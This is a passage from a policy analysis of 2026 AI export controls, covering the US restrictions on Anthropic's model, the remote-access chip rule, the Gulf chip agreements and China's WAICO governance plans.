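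In the negotiations, however, the government obtained changes to the product. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic from Lutnick's letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately offered the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to test them.

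Of the three uses of licensing, this one came closest to a frontier safety standard. Officials objected to a dangerous capability, the developer changed the safeguards, and government researchers tested the result. But a standard has to set out what later developers must do, and Lutnick's commitments bind only Anthropic. Spencer Fane points out that their specific terms have not been disclosed. Commerce can reimpose the controls if "circumstances change" or if it thinks Anthropic has broken its commitments. There are no published criteria for that decision, and Anthropic has no right to a hearing.

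Other companies still noticed. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Trump's June order on voluntary early access had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not use the order's process. Spencer Fane calls this coercive in practice, which seems fair, since a developer that declines would risk its foreign revenue.

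Foreign customers had no part in any of this, but it affects them too. The new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did. A programmer in Nairobi who gets a refusal, or an answer from a weaker model, is subject to a product default that came out of talks between Anthropic and American officials. The default may well be sensible, but it reached Kenya without a treaty, a contract clause or the involvement of a Kenyan regulator, and the Kenyan government could have stopped it only by blocking the product.

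### Kerry's argument about lost trust

Cameron Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued on the day that access returned that the administration had "set fire to its own strategy" of exporting American AI. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) draws on his experience as acting commerce secretary in 2013, when newspapers published files leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). An NSA slide carried the logos of American internet companies, and early reports wrongly claimed that the agency was tapping directly into their servers. President Obama then reassured Americans that the program did not apply to US citizens, which Kerry says alarmed everyone else.

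Foreign customers began looking for data centers and service providers outside the United States. The Obama administration declassified documents and added safeguards, but the distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to America. Kerry thinks the June order repeated the mistake because it treated allies as adversaries. The order gave a German ministry the same status as a Russian spy agency. He quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology sovereignty, calling the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. He also counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 projects to develop their own AI.

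The comparison is good, but it suggests a smaller effect than Kerry's fire metaphor does. American companies still dominate the European cloud market more than a decade after Snowden, despite the court rulings and the talk of a European internet. Distrust slowed their business and raised their costs but did not drive them out. Governments had also started most of those 135 projects for reasons that predate June 2026, as Kerry acknowledges when he describes the ambitions as already smoldering. He wrote too early to have evidence of canceled contracts.

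His argument that the policy contradicts itself is stronger. The United States was inviting foreign governments to build on a full American AI stack while showing them that its best models could become unavailable over a weekend. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, went further in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), saying the order showed that the thinking behind the export program was "no longer relevant" to American decision makers. Ball overstated the case, since the program has continued, but a foreign minister might reasonably have drawn the same conclusion in June.

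Defending the administration, Commerce spokesman Benno Kass said after the first easing that officials had worked for two weeks to keep America in the lead "while safeguarding our security". On this view, selling something so powerful means accepting a short interruption, and buyers should be reassured that somebody checks. That argument would be more persuasive if buyers could see what the officials check for. Kerry proposes a law requiring developers to assess risks and be open, together with joint reviews through the international network of government safety institutes. Anthropic similarly accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asks for a transparent process based on technical facts.

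### Renting chips across a border

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent them. It could sign a contract with a data center in a country such as Malaysia, send its data there over the internet and train a model without importing any chips. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the committee's chair, Representative John Moolenaar, called this kind of arrangement a loophole that China had exploited for years.

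The rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop buyers from escaping restrictions in this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Unusually, the bureau attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS had spent years telling companies that remote use was not an export. The new rule mostly avoids that difficulty by requiring a licence for the chips themselves. Anyone who exports, resells or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data center that supplies significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places.

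"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, or less than 2 per cent of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres networked to work as a unified whole count together, so operators cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer across such sites. The duty also applies to later changes. If an operator in Thailand buys chips to serve Thai banks and signs a large Chinese client two years later, it needs a licence at that point, even if it had no such plan when it bought the chips.

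Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case, so this is not a complete ban. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, so a Chinese retailer can still rent chips in Singapore to recommend products to its customers.

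The second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS's stated reason is that the risk of diversion is higher than normal in these five countries. The concern has at least some specific basis in Singapore, where American officials suspect a company called Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

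Companies with US headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter files the necessary reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Jakarta with some paperwork, while an Indonesian competitor has to wait for a licence. The first part of the rule still applies to the American company, so it needs a licence to rent significant computing power to a Chinese developer, whether the data center is in Jakarta or anywhere else.

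BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the possible penalties include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the American export control system. It may put individual foreign companies on the Entity List, which bars them from receiving many American goods without a licence, or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions are the least targeted of these penalties. For example, if Brazilian customs officers were careless about AI chips, import restrictions could hurt Brazilian exporters who have nothing to do with the chips.

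These measures enforce security conditions. Operators must know who their customers are and who owns them, chip sellers must investigate buyers, and governments have a reason to police both. BIS mentions catastrophic dangers, including the use of advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and responds by limiting who can get the computing power. Under these conditions, neither a Chinese developer with a licence nor a Brazilian developer using legally exported chips would have to test its model for that danger. The same rule removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. After that, American export law had detailed published limits on renting out 760 older chips, but its main control on the most capable closed models was the possibility of another private letter.

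### When a restriction sends buyers elsewhere

A cutoff shows that the supplier can carry one out, and every other customer then thinks it more likely to happen to them. Their estimate does not return to its old level when access is restored. A buyer choosing between two models has to weigh the better one's advantage against the chance of losing it and the disruption that would follow. Losing Fable 5 for 18 days was a nuisance for a student writing essays, but a hospital that had built its appointment system around the model might have had to close its booking desk. Even a small chance of a repeat could justify the hospital paying for a second supplier.

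A firm can add that second supplier without dropping the first. Spencer Fane advises company lawyers to make vendors show that they can move to another model, and to cover sudden government action in their contracts. This advice is probably a better guide to how most firms will react than speeches about sovereignty. They will keep the American model and pay for a backup. But once the backup works, the next threat to cut them off will put less pressure on them.

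Models are much easier to replace than chips. A customer who loses Fable 5 can download an open-weight model that weekend, even if it is worse. An operator in Thailand that loses its Chinese customers because of the November rule may be angry, but it cannot easily fill its data center without American-designed processors. It will probably comply, or keep its Chinese business below the threshold. This gives the United States strong leverage, which BIS uses to get the control over hardware that it asks for.

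Several former officials expected customers to turn to Chinese models. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the commerce secretary, thought that much of the world would now prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. Emily Weinstein, another former Commerce official, saw a resemblance to the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, because China can offer cheap or free models together with the infrastructure to run them. When asked what the June order would mean for the spread of American technology, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said it was "too early to tell". He had reason to be tactful, because his country wants American chips.

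At the end of June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, ten new partners joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain grouping (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). They included Germany and the European Union, whose officials had been complaining about the cutoff. Because the declaration they signed is non-binding, this is weak evidence of confidence in American models. But it does suggest that governments can resent a supplier's power and still want to stay close to it.

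For safety, where departing customers go matters more than how many leave. The think tank CEPA notes that many Chinese systems have fewer guardrails than Fable 5 and will probably match its abilities within months. A security team in São Paulo that switched to one of them in June would no longer have been subject to the American licence, Anthropic's classifiers or its monitoring for misuse. If that team later meant to do harm, nobody at Anthropic or CAISI would be able to notice.

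## Chip agreements with the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS said it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, Trump attended the unveiling of a data-center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The National (2025) reported an estimate by Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation that this would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. The Diffusion Rule's cap for a country like the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was about 50,000 older chips.

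Saudi Arabia and Qatar also have chip agreements with Washington. Buyers in all three countries accept American security conditions, and the UAE's main AI company had already promised to give up its Chinese suppliers. The Gulf is therefore the best place to look for evidence that access to chips changes buyers' behavior.

### What Washington promised and what has arrived

G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the Abu Dhabi campus. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Lutnick said American companies will operate the data centers and sell cloud services from them across the region (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The two governments reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

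BIS approved American companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, to use advanced chips in the UAE before G42 could buy its own. In November 2025, Commerce approved sales to G42 and to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. Each could buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025).

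The first Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The progress of construction is less clear. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) set out a plan for 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the campus, in 2026. The embassy later raised that year's figure to 500 megawatts, but in late October 2026 EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the first 200 megawatts as expected.

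In July 2026 BIS dropped the licence requirement for advanced chips sent to approved buyers in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists these buyers as Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies. Other companies there, including state-owned ones, still need a licence or a place on the list. BIS also moved the UAE into an export group of NATO countries and other allies, which does not include Saudi Arabia. The UAE is the only member of that group outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which supplier countries coordinate their controls on sensitive goods, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026).

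Humain has nevertheless started operating. By the end of August 2026 it was serving customers on chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* that Amazon was also ready to launch a Saudi cloud project within the year. In October Humain added 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing to its plans, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). When Commerce approved Humain's chips, it did not announce any division between Saudi and American operators.

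The U.S. Department of Commerce announced a chip agreement with Qatar on 23 November 2026. It agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centers in Qatar. At Heim's ratio of about 2 kilowatts per chip, 300,000 chips would need about 600 megawatts. QAI's limit is nearly three times what Commerce approved for either G42 or Humain in 2025, though Commerce has not named the type of chip. QAI and the American operators still have to buy the chips and find the power to run them.

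### The conditions, taking Qatar as the example

The US Commerce Department says the Qatar deal includes requirements on physical access, remote access and customer checks, and compares them to those in its earlier Gulf deals. It gives no details, so the following describes what such requirements normally involve.

Physical security is meant to stop anyone from removing chips from the building or tampering with them. An operator needs guards, locked rooms and a record of which chip sits in which rack. This is probably the easiest condition to verify, because an inspector can visit and count the chips.

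The operator also has to control remote access, because counting chips doesn't show who is using them. It must decide which customers may log in and what they can reach, and monitor its own engineers, who could let others in.

Know-your-customer checks, an idea taken from banking, require data center operators to find out who is behind an account. A company registered in Doha may have a Chinese parent, or a Qatari parent with a Chinese investor. The Bureau of Industry and Security already expects data centers to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control under the November rule on remote access. The American and UAE governments promised to work together to strengthen these checks in the UAE.

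The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will monitor compliance in Qatar "on an ongoing basis", but the Commerce Department has not announced how often inspectors may visit, what records they can see or what the penalty is for a breach. In the UAE, BIS has an export control officer who works with local authorities to catch buyers diverting American goods.

The Commerce Department's announcement does not mention Chinese equipment or partners either. The agreement may restrict them, as G42's and Humain's own promises do, but outsiders cannot tell.

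Whether an American company or QAI operates a data center may matter more than any of these conditions. An American company that lets a forbidden customer use its Qatari data center can be prosecuted in the United States and lose future licences, whereas QAI mainly risks losing future chips. But the terms are a little unclear. Commerce says the 200,000 chips will go to data centers "operated by U.S. companies", while Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) says American companies own the data centers. A Qatari fund could own a building that Microsoft runs. Microsoft would then control the logins, but the fund would decide what happened to the site when the contract ended.

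### Which terms are public

| Terms | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| UAE campus, May 2025 | Press release |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Short official statement |
| Licence-free chips for the UAE, July 2026 | Full legal text |
| Qatar deal, November 2026 | Press release |
| G42's promises about China | News reports |
| G42's agreement with Microsoft and its tracking system | Embassy's summary |

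Qatar and the United States also signed an agreement and a memorandum on AI and critical minerals in Washington that week, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026).

The one full legal text contains very little about data-center security. In it, BIS lists who may receive chips in the UAE and when some approvals expire, but sets no rules for G42's guards, logins or customers. BIS's separate restrictions on dangerous uses and forbidden users still apply after approval. Any further duties must come from elsewhere. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the November 2025 approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with the companies. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that people familiar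 with those approvals would not describe the security conditions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the terms of Microsoft's approvals "very strict" without listing them.

### What G42 changed

G42, an Emirati AI company, began to cut ties with Chinese suppliers before these agreements. Around 2024 it told American lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its holdings in Chinese companies. It had also promised to divest from Huawei, which Hawkins reports allowed Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42 that year. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

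The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which the two companies drew up in consultation with both governments. The UAE Embassy describes the agreement's standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI as binding.

More recently, G42 has been piloting a compliance system called the Common Operating Picture. According to the embassy, the system uses cryptography to track every workload on a cluster, down to individual tokens (usually the small pieces of text that a model processes). Automated monitoring checks that only authorized users are on the cluster, and American partners can see the results in real time. If the system works as described, it provides much closer oversight than occasional inspections. But G42 runs the pilot on its own machines, and Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of economic affairs, calls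 it a "voluntary framework".

G42 is a fairly strong example of American leverage. American officials wanted the company to move away from Chinese technology, and it had little reason to give up its Chinese equipment and investments unprompted. The American chips offered in return were also scarce, though Huawei tried to sell the UAE its own AI chips while Washington was still worried about leaks to China, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026).

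Evidence that G42 kept its promises is thinner. Most of it comes from G42, the Emirati government and American officials who support the deals, and no independent auditor has published a review of the company's suppliers or shareholdings. Microsoft's money must also have influenced G42, but I would still be surprised if the company had cut these ties without the prospect of American chips.

 

Humain has publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment. That is weaker evidence, because promising not to buy something is easier than giving up existing suppliers and investments.

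BIS's approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027. By then, the two must "become U.S. companies" or apply to keep their status. BIS does not define the phrase. G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). If a national champion like G42 became American to get chips, that would be strong evidence of U.S. leverage. But G42 may prefer to apply, since the commerce secretary has to decide such requests within 30 days.

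In the July rule, BIS credited the UAE's export controls, but it also cited decades of cooperation against Iran, help during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. Other governments buying chips might conclude that military help and investment count for as much as careful handling of the chips.

### Whether any condition covers the models

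Commerce has not announced a model-testing requirement for any of the three countries. Under the announced terms, QAI could train a powerful model without checking whether it could help someone build a biological weapon.

The "responsible AI" part of G42's agreement with Microsoft comes closest to an exception. It might include limits on use, or even tests, but the embassy's summary mentions no threshold or procedure. There is also no sign that it applies to Humain or QAI. Models that American companies run in the Gulf may have gone through voluntary government testing in the United States, but that testing would have happened without these deals.

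The embassy currently presents G42's tracking system only as a way to detect unauthorized users, but it could also be useful for safety. Because the system records every workload, it might reveal a very large training run, and officials could then ask what the developer had tested. Giving up suppliers and investments was probably harder for G42 than submitting a model to a test would be, so the lack of a testing requirement is probably due more to Washington not requesting one than to G42 being unwilling to accept it.

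### Verification, dependence and bargaining power

Some national security officials in the Trump administration worried that the Gulf states' ties to Beijing could let China's military benefit from the chips or the AI systems. Secret conditions and a voluntary tracking system do little to address that concern. The July rule may also give BIS fewer chances to intervene, because BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year. Exporters must still keep records.

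Supporters reply that the security is strict. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, cited "rigorous security guarantees" and said the partnerships would help lock in American technology in the region, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025). Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the UAE's new export status would strengthen AI security (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026). Both men have a stake in the deals. A better reply is that a few large sites, many of them run by American operators, are easier to monitor than the same chips spread among hundreds of small buyers. This argument applies less to the chips that G42, Humain and QAI run themselves.

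The deals also make the United States dependent on the Gulf. American companies that move computing there need local power, land and protection. ServerNews reports that Iranian drones have damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and that Iran has threatened to destroy the OpenAI project on the Abu Dhabi campus. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, thinks the United States needs partners with capital and energy to win the AI race. He may be right about the money, but Washington will hesitate to cut off a data center that American customers rely on.

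This gives the Gulf governments more bargaining power. The UAE already had a lot, having promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. ServerNews, citing the Wall Street Journal, also describes a possible conflict of interest: investors from the Middle East, including the UAE, planned to put $500 million into World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company from which Trump reported $263 million in income. These connections make it harder to know whether officials would enforce a condition against such a buyer, though they don't prove that anyone bought an export approval.

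Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute sees the timing differently, arguing in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) that writing security standards into the deals now will encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese alternatives. Setting terms while buyers still need the chips makes sense, but a government in Nairobi or Jakarta can't adopt standards it isn't allowed to read. Gulf buyers will also need newer chips as their current ones age, which will give BIS further chances to refuse. The first may come in April 2027, when BIS must decide whether to let G42's approval lapse. Doing so would risk offending the Emirati government, which helped the United States in a war.

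## China's governance plans and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's AI governance documents are public and bind almost nobody, unlike the American security conditions in the Gulf, which are binding and mostly secret. Since 2023, Chinese leaders and ministries have issued an initiative and three action plans on how the world should govern AI, and in July 2026 China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China has not announced that buyers of its AI must endorse these documents or join WAICO, so the influence of its plans depends on how attractive other governments find them.

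### From a president's initiative to ministry plans

Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure program. Through the initiative, China asked governments to "respect other countries' national sovereignty" when supplying AI products and services abroad, according to TNW's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. This is an unusual rule for an exporter to propose because it limits what a supplier may demand. A ministry that bought a Chinese model could cite it if Beijing tried to influence how the ministry regulated the model. But the same principle would make it awkward for Beijing to insist on a safety test the buyer did not want.

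China then took the idea to the United Nations, where the General Assembly in 2024 adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. Arindrajit Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) traces the resolution to a "group of friends" of 80 countries and UN bodies, co-chaired by China and Zambia. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, which makes the consensus less significant.

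Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, when he presented the 13-point Action Plan. On 17 July 2026, the day after WAICO's founding ceremony, the Chinese government released two more plans. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and other departments issued one on AI cooperation, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). The industry ministry helped guide the drafting of the other, which covers ethics.

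Planning agencies can run programs, so their involvement makes it more likely that the documents will be carried out. But their main job is to promote economic growth, so they are likely to write less carefully about restraining AI than about building it.

### What the 2025 plan would do

Much of the Action Plan concerns infrastructure. China wants countries to build data centers, networks and computing power faster, and to help developing countries get their share. Developing countries do face a shortage, because the United States and China control so much of the world's computing power. Chinese companies sell the equipment, so China can help these countries and also profit.

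The plan also encourages open-source sharing of code and models. Chinese officials have since described the country's low-cost open models as a public good that could narrow global inequality in AI, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). These models may be the most useful thing China offers, and a university in Dar es Salaam can use them even if its government hasn't signed any agreement.

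For technical standards, China turns to existing organizations. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency, while ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) bring together national standards bodies, including American and European ones. A Chinese proposal would have to get through committees where China's rivals also sit, so these organizations are poorly suited to building a separate Chinese system. China can still gain from them, because a company whose experts draft a standard may write it around products the company already makes, and its competitors then have to adapt. However, standards usually stay voluntary until a law or contract requires them.

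Finally, China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Developing countries have a reason to support this, because they are a majority in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote. Basu suspects that Beijing also favors the UN because it increasingly believes it can control the organization. He gives little evidence for this, but China can benefit without controlling the UN, because the UN works slowly and rarely binds its members.

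### The safety passages

On safety, the Action Plan proposes graded risk management, AI testing systems, sharing information about threats, traceability, and mutual recognition of safety assessments. A serious frontier safety standard would need most of these, but China presents them as subjects for cooperation and leaves out the details that would turn them into rules.

Graded risk management means sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and regulating the dangerous ones more strictly. Regulators could decide which systems belong in the top grade by the amount of computing used in training, as the American AI Diffusion Rule did, or by the results of a capability test. The Action Plan uses neither, so a government could put political speech in its top grade and skill at cyberattacks in a lower one, and still say it was following the plan.

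The proposal on testing has a similar gap. A useful test needs a method, somebody to run it, and a threshold for delaying a model's release. "Safety testing" could mean checking whether a chatbot insults the head of state at one laboratory, and whether it can help someone grow a dangerous virus at another. Translation adds to the confusion, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Xinhua's English summary of the 2026 cooperation plan uses "AI security", while LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) uses "AI safety".

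Threat sharing is probably the easiest of these proposals to carry out, because countries can do it without agreeing on values or even on thresholds. If engineers in Hangzhou found that a model could break into a common type of hospital software, they could warn hospitals everywhere. But they would have to admit a flaw in a Chinese product and know whom to call. The plan does not require anyone to report such flaws.

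Traceability means keeping records that connect an AI service to the people who provide and use it, so that officials can investigate misuse. Such records could help police catch someone who had used a chatbot to plan an attack, but also find everyone who had asked it about a protest. Traceability is hard to combine with open-source sharing, because only the user has a log of what a downloaded model does on a private computer. China promotes both in the same plan without explaining how to reconcile them.

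Mutual recognition of safety assessments matters most for fragmentation. A regulator in Nairobi could accept a test report from a laboratory in Shanghai instead of repeating the tests. Kenya would save money, and the developer would not have to pass a slightly different test in every country. The two governments would first have to agree on a method and trust each other's laboratories. In practice, it would be rather one-sided, because Kenya would accept many Chinese reports and issue few of its own.

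This proposal at least weakens the case that China set out to split safety standards. But proposals are easy to make, and it would be much more convincing if Beijing accepted a foreign laboratory's assessment of a Chinese model, especially an unfavorable one.

### The plans of July 2026

The cooperation plan has eight parts. Five are about making or using AI: supplying data, widening access to computing power, sharing open-source technology, applying AI in industry and public services, and training people. The other three cover rules and standards, safety governance, and the use of AI for good. LexisNexis also mentions platforms for industrial cooperation and support for AI agents. The Shanghai government says the plan encourages countries to build international open-source communities together. The NDRC released the plan with ten case studies of Chinese AI cooperation abroad, which a foreign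 ministry could read as marketing.

The research firm Trivium China notes that the plan does not name WAICO, but calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list" (*New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026)). If that is right, China's planning agency drafted WAICO's agenda before the organization had started work, though the other members can still change that draft.

According to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the ethics plan calls for oversight throughout an AI system's life, risk-based regulation, and clearer responsibilities for AI developers and deployers. It also supports research on explainability, or ways to show why a model gave a particular answer. This could be valuable for advanced models, whose developers often cannot explain their behavior. But the plan also calls on countries to develop approaches suited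 to their national circumstances, which leaves each government free to decide what ethical oversight means. One of its more definite measures is to add AI ethics to China's national education system.

Official announcements show how unevenly China has followed up on its proposals.

| Proposal | Body, money or deadline announced by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training for developing countries | 5,000 places over five years |
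| A world AI cooperation organization | WAICO, with 38 signatories and a Shanghai headquarters |
| Joint work on infrastructure and talent | Cooperation centers with BRICS and Laos |
| Open-source sharing and common technical standards | Included in WAICO's functions |
| Ethics | A promise of support from China's industry ministry |
| Risk testing, threat sharing and mutual recognition | A part of the 2026 plan on safety governance; no testing body named |

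The BRICS center opened in January 2025, before the Action Plan, so China cannot really count it as a result of that plan. Xinhua's and LexisNexis' summaries of the cooperation plan mention no budget or deadline.

Xi promised the training places in his speech at the Shanghai conference, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). TNW cautions that the figure comes from state media and has not been independently confirmed. It amounts to 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, or about 27 a year for each of WAICO's other members if they got all of them. That is not many engineers, but 27 officials could easily be everyone who works on AI policy in a small country's government. If they all learn about AI regulation from Chinese instructors, the courses may influence that country's laws more than any of the plans do.

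### Who signed, and when

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). TNW counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. South Africa and Indonesia were among the signatories, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), but the United States did not sign.

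Nine more countries signed within about a month. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 38.

The total was still 38 on 9 November, when Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China hoped more countries would join (Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The summer rush had apparently ended. American pressure may have discouraged some governments, but more likely the most interested ones had signed first.

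Signing the agreement is only a first step. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported, and Guo said China was the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). So for nearly four months after the ceremony, WAICO had dozens of founding members but no ratifications. In November, Guo was still talking about bringing the organization into operation.

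### What members have agreed to

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is therefore not a UN agency. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres still attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. China Economic Review, citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes it as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system. That fits poorly with China's insistence on the UN as the main channel. Chinese officials say WAICO will support the UN's work and help carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation.

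The agreement covers WAICO's purpose, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, according to Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). The official summaries give the purpose and principles but omit the voting rule, the members' financial contributions and the terms for leaving. Those missing details would show how much control China has. The principle of sovereign equality suggests that members might have equal votes, or that decisions might need every member's consent. But if China provided most of the money and staff, it could decide which projects went ahead without outvoting anyone.

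WAICO's first priority is to help members build their AI capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation. The second is to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, much like the American export program with its approved packages. WAICO's members can in principle supply technology as well as buy it, but for most kinds of advanced AI the supplier will be Chinese. The third priority is a fairer system of global governance, with a stronger role for the UN.

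The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a grouping of mostly post-Soviet countries, gives a more technical list of WAICO's functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). WAICO is to harmonize technical standards, make different countries' AI systems work together, support open-source development, and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. This work could produce a safety standard, but harmonizing standards often means agreeing on technical details such as file formats, so that a Kazakh hospital can read data from a Chinese scanner.

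No official account of WAICO up to mid-November mentions it adopting a safety standard, and it was unlikely to have had time to agree on one while it was still setting itself up. The Digital Policy Alert database lists the agreement under "design and testing standards", but that category does not mean that a standard exists.

WAICO might also find it hard to adopt a strict standard later. Xinhua reports an assurance that membership will not affect a country's cooperation with others or bring "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. A government could argue that a test for biological weapons capability is a necessary constraint, but countries that joined on this assurance may object to any rule that burdens them.

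If WAICO's members did agree on a test for dangerous capabilities, it would not cover American developers, because the United States is not a member. The test could still do a lot of good, because most of the prominent open-weight models are Chinese. But China would have the most to lose from it of any member, and China could already require its own companies to run such a test without WAICO's help.

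### A public good or state control

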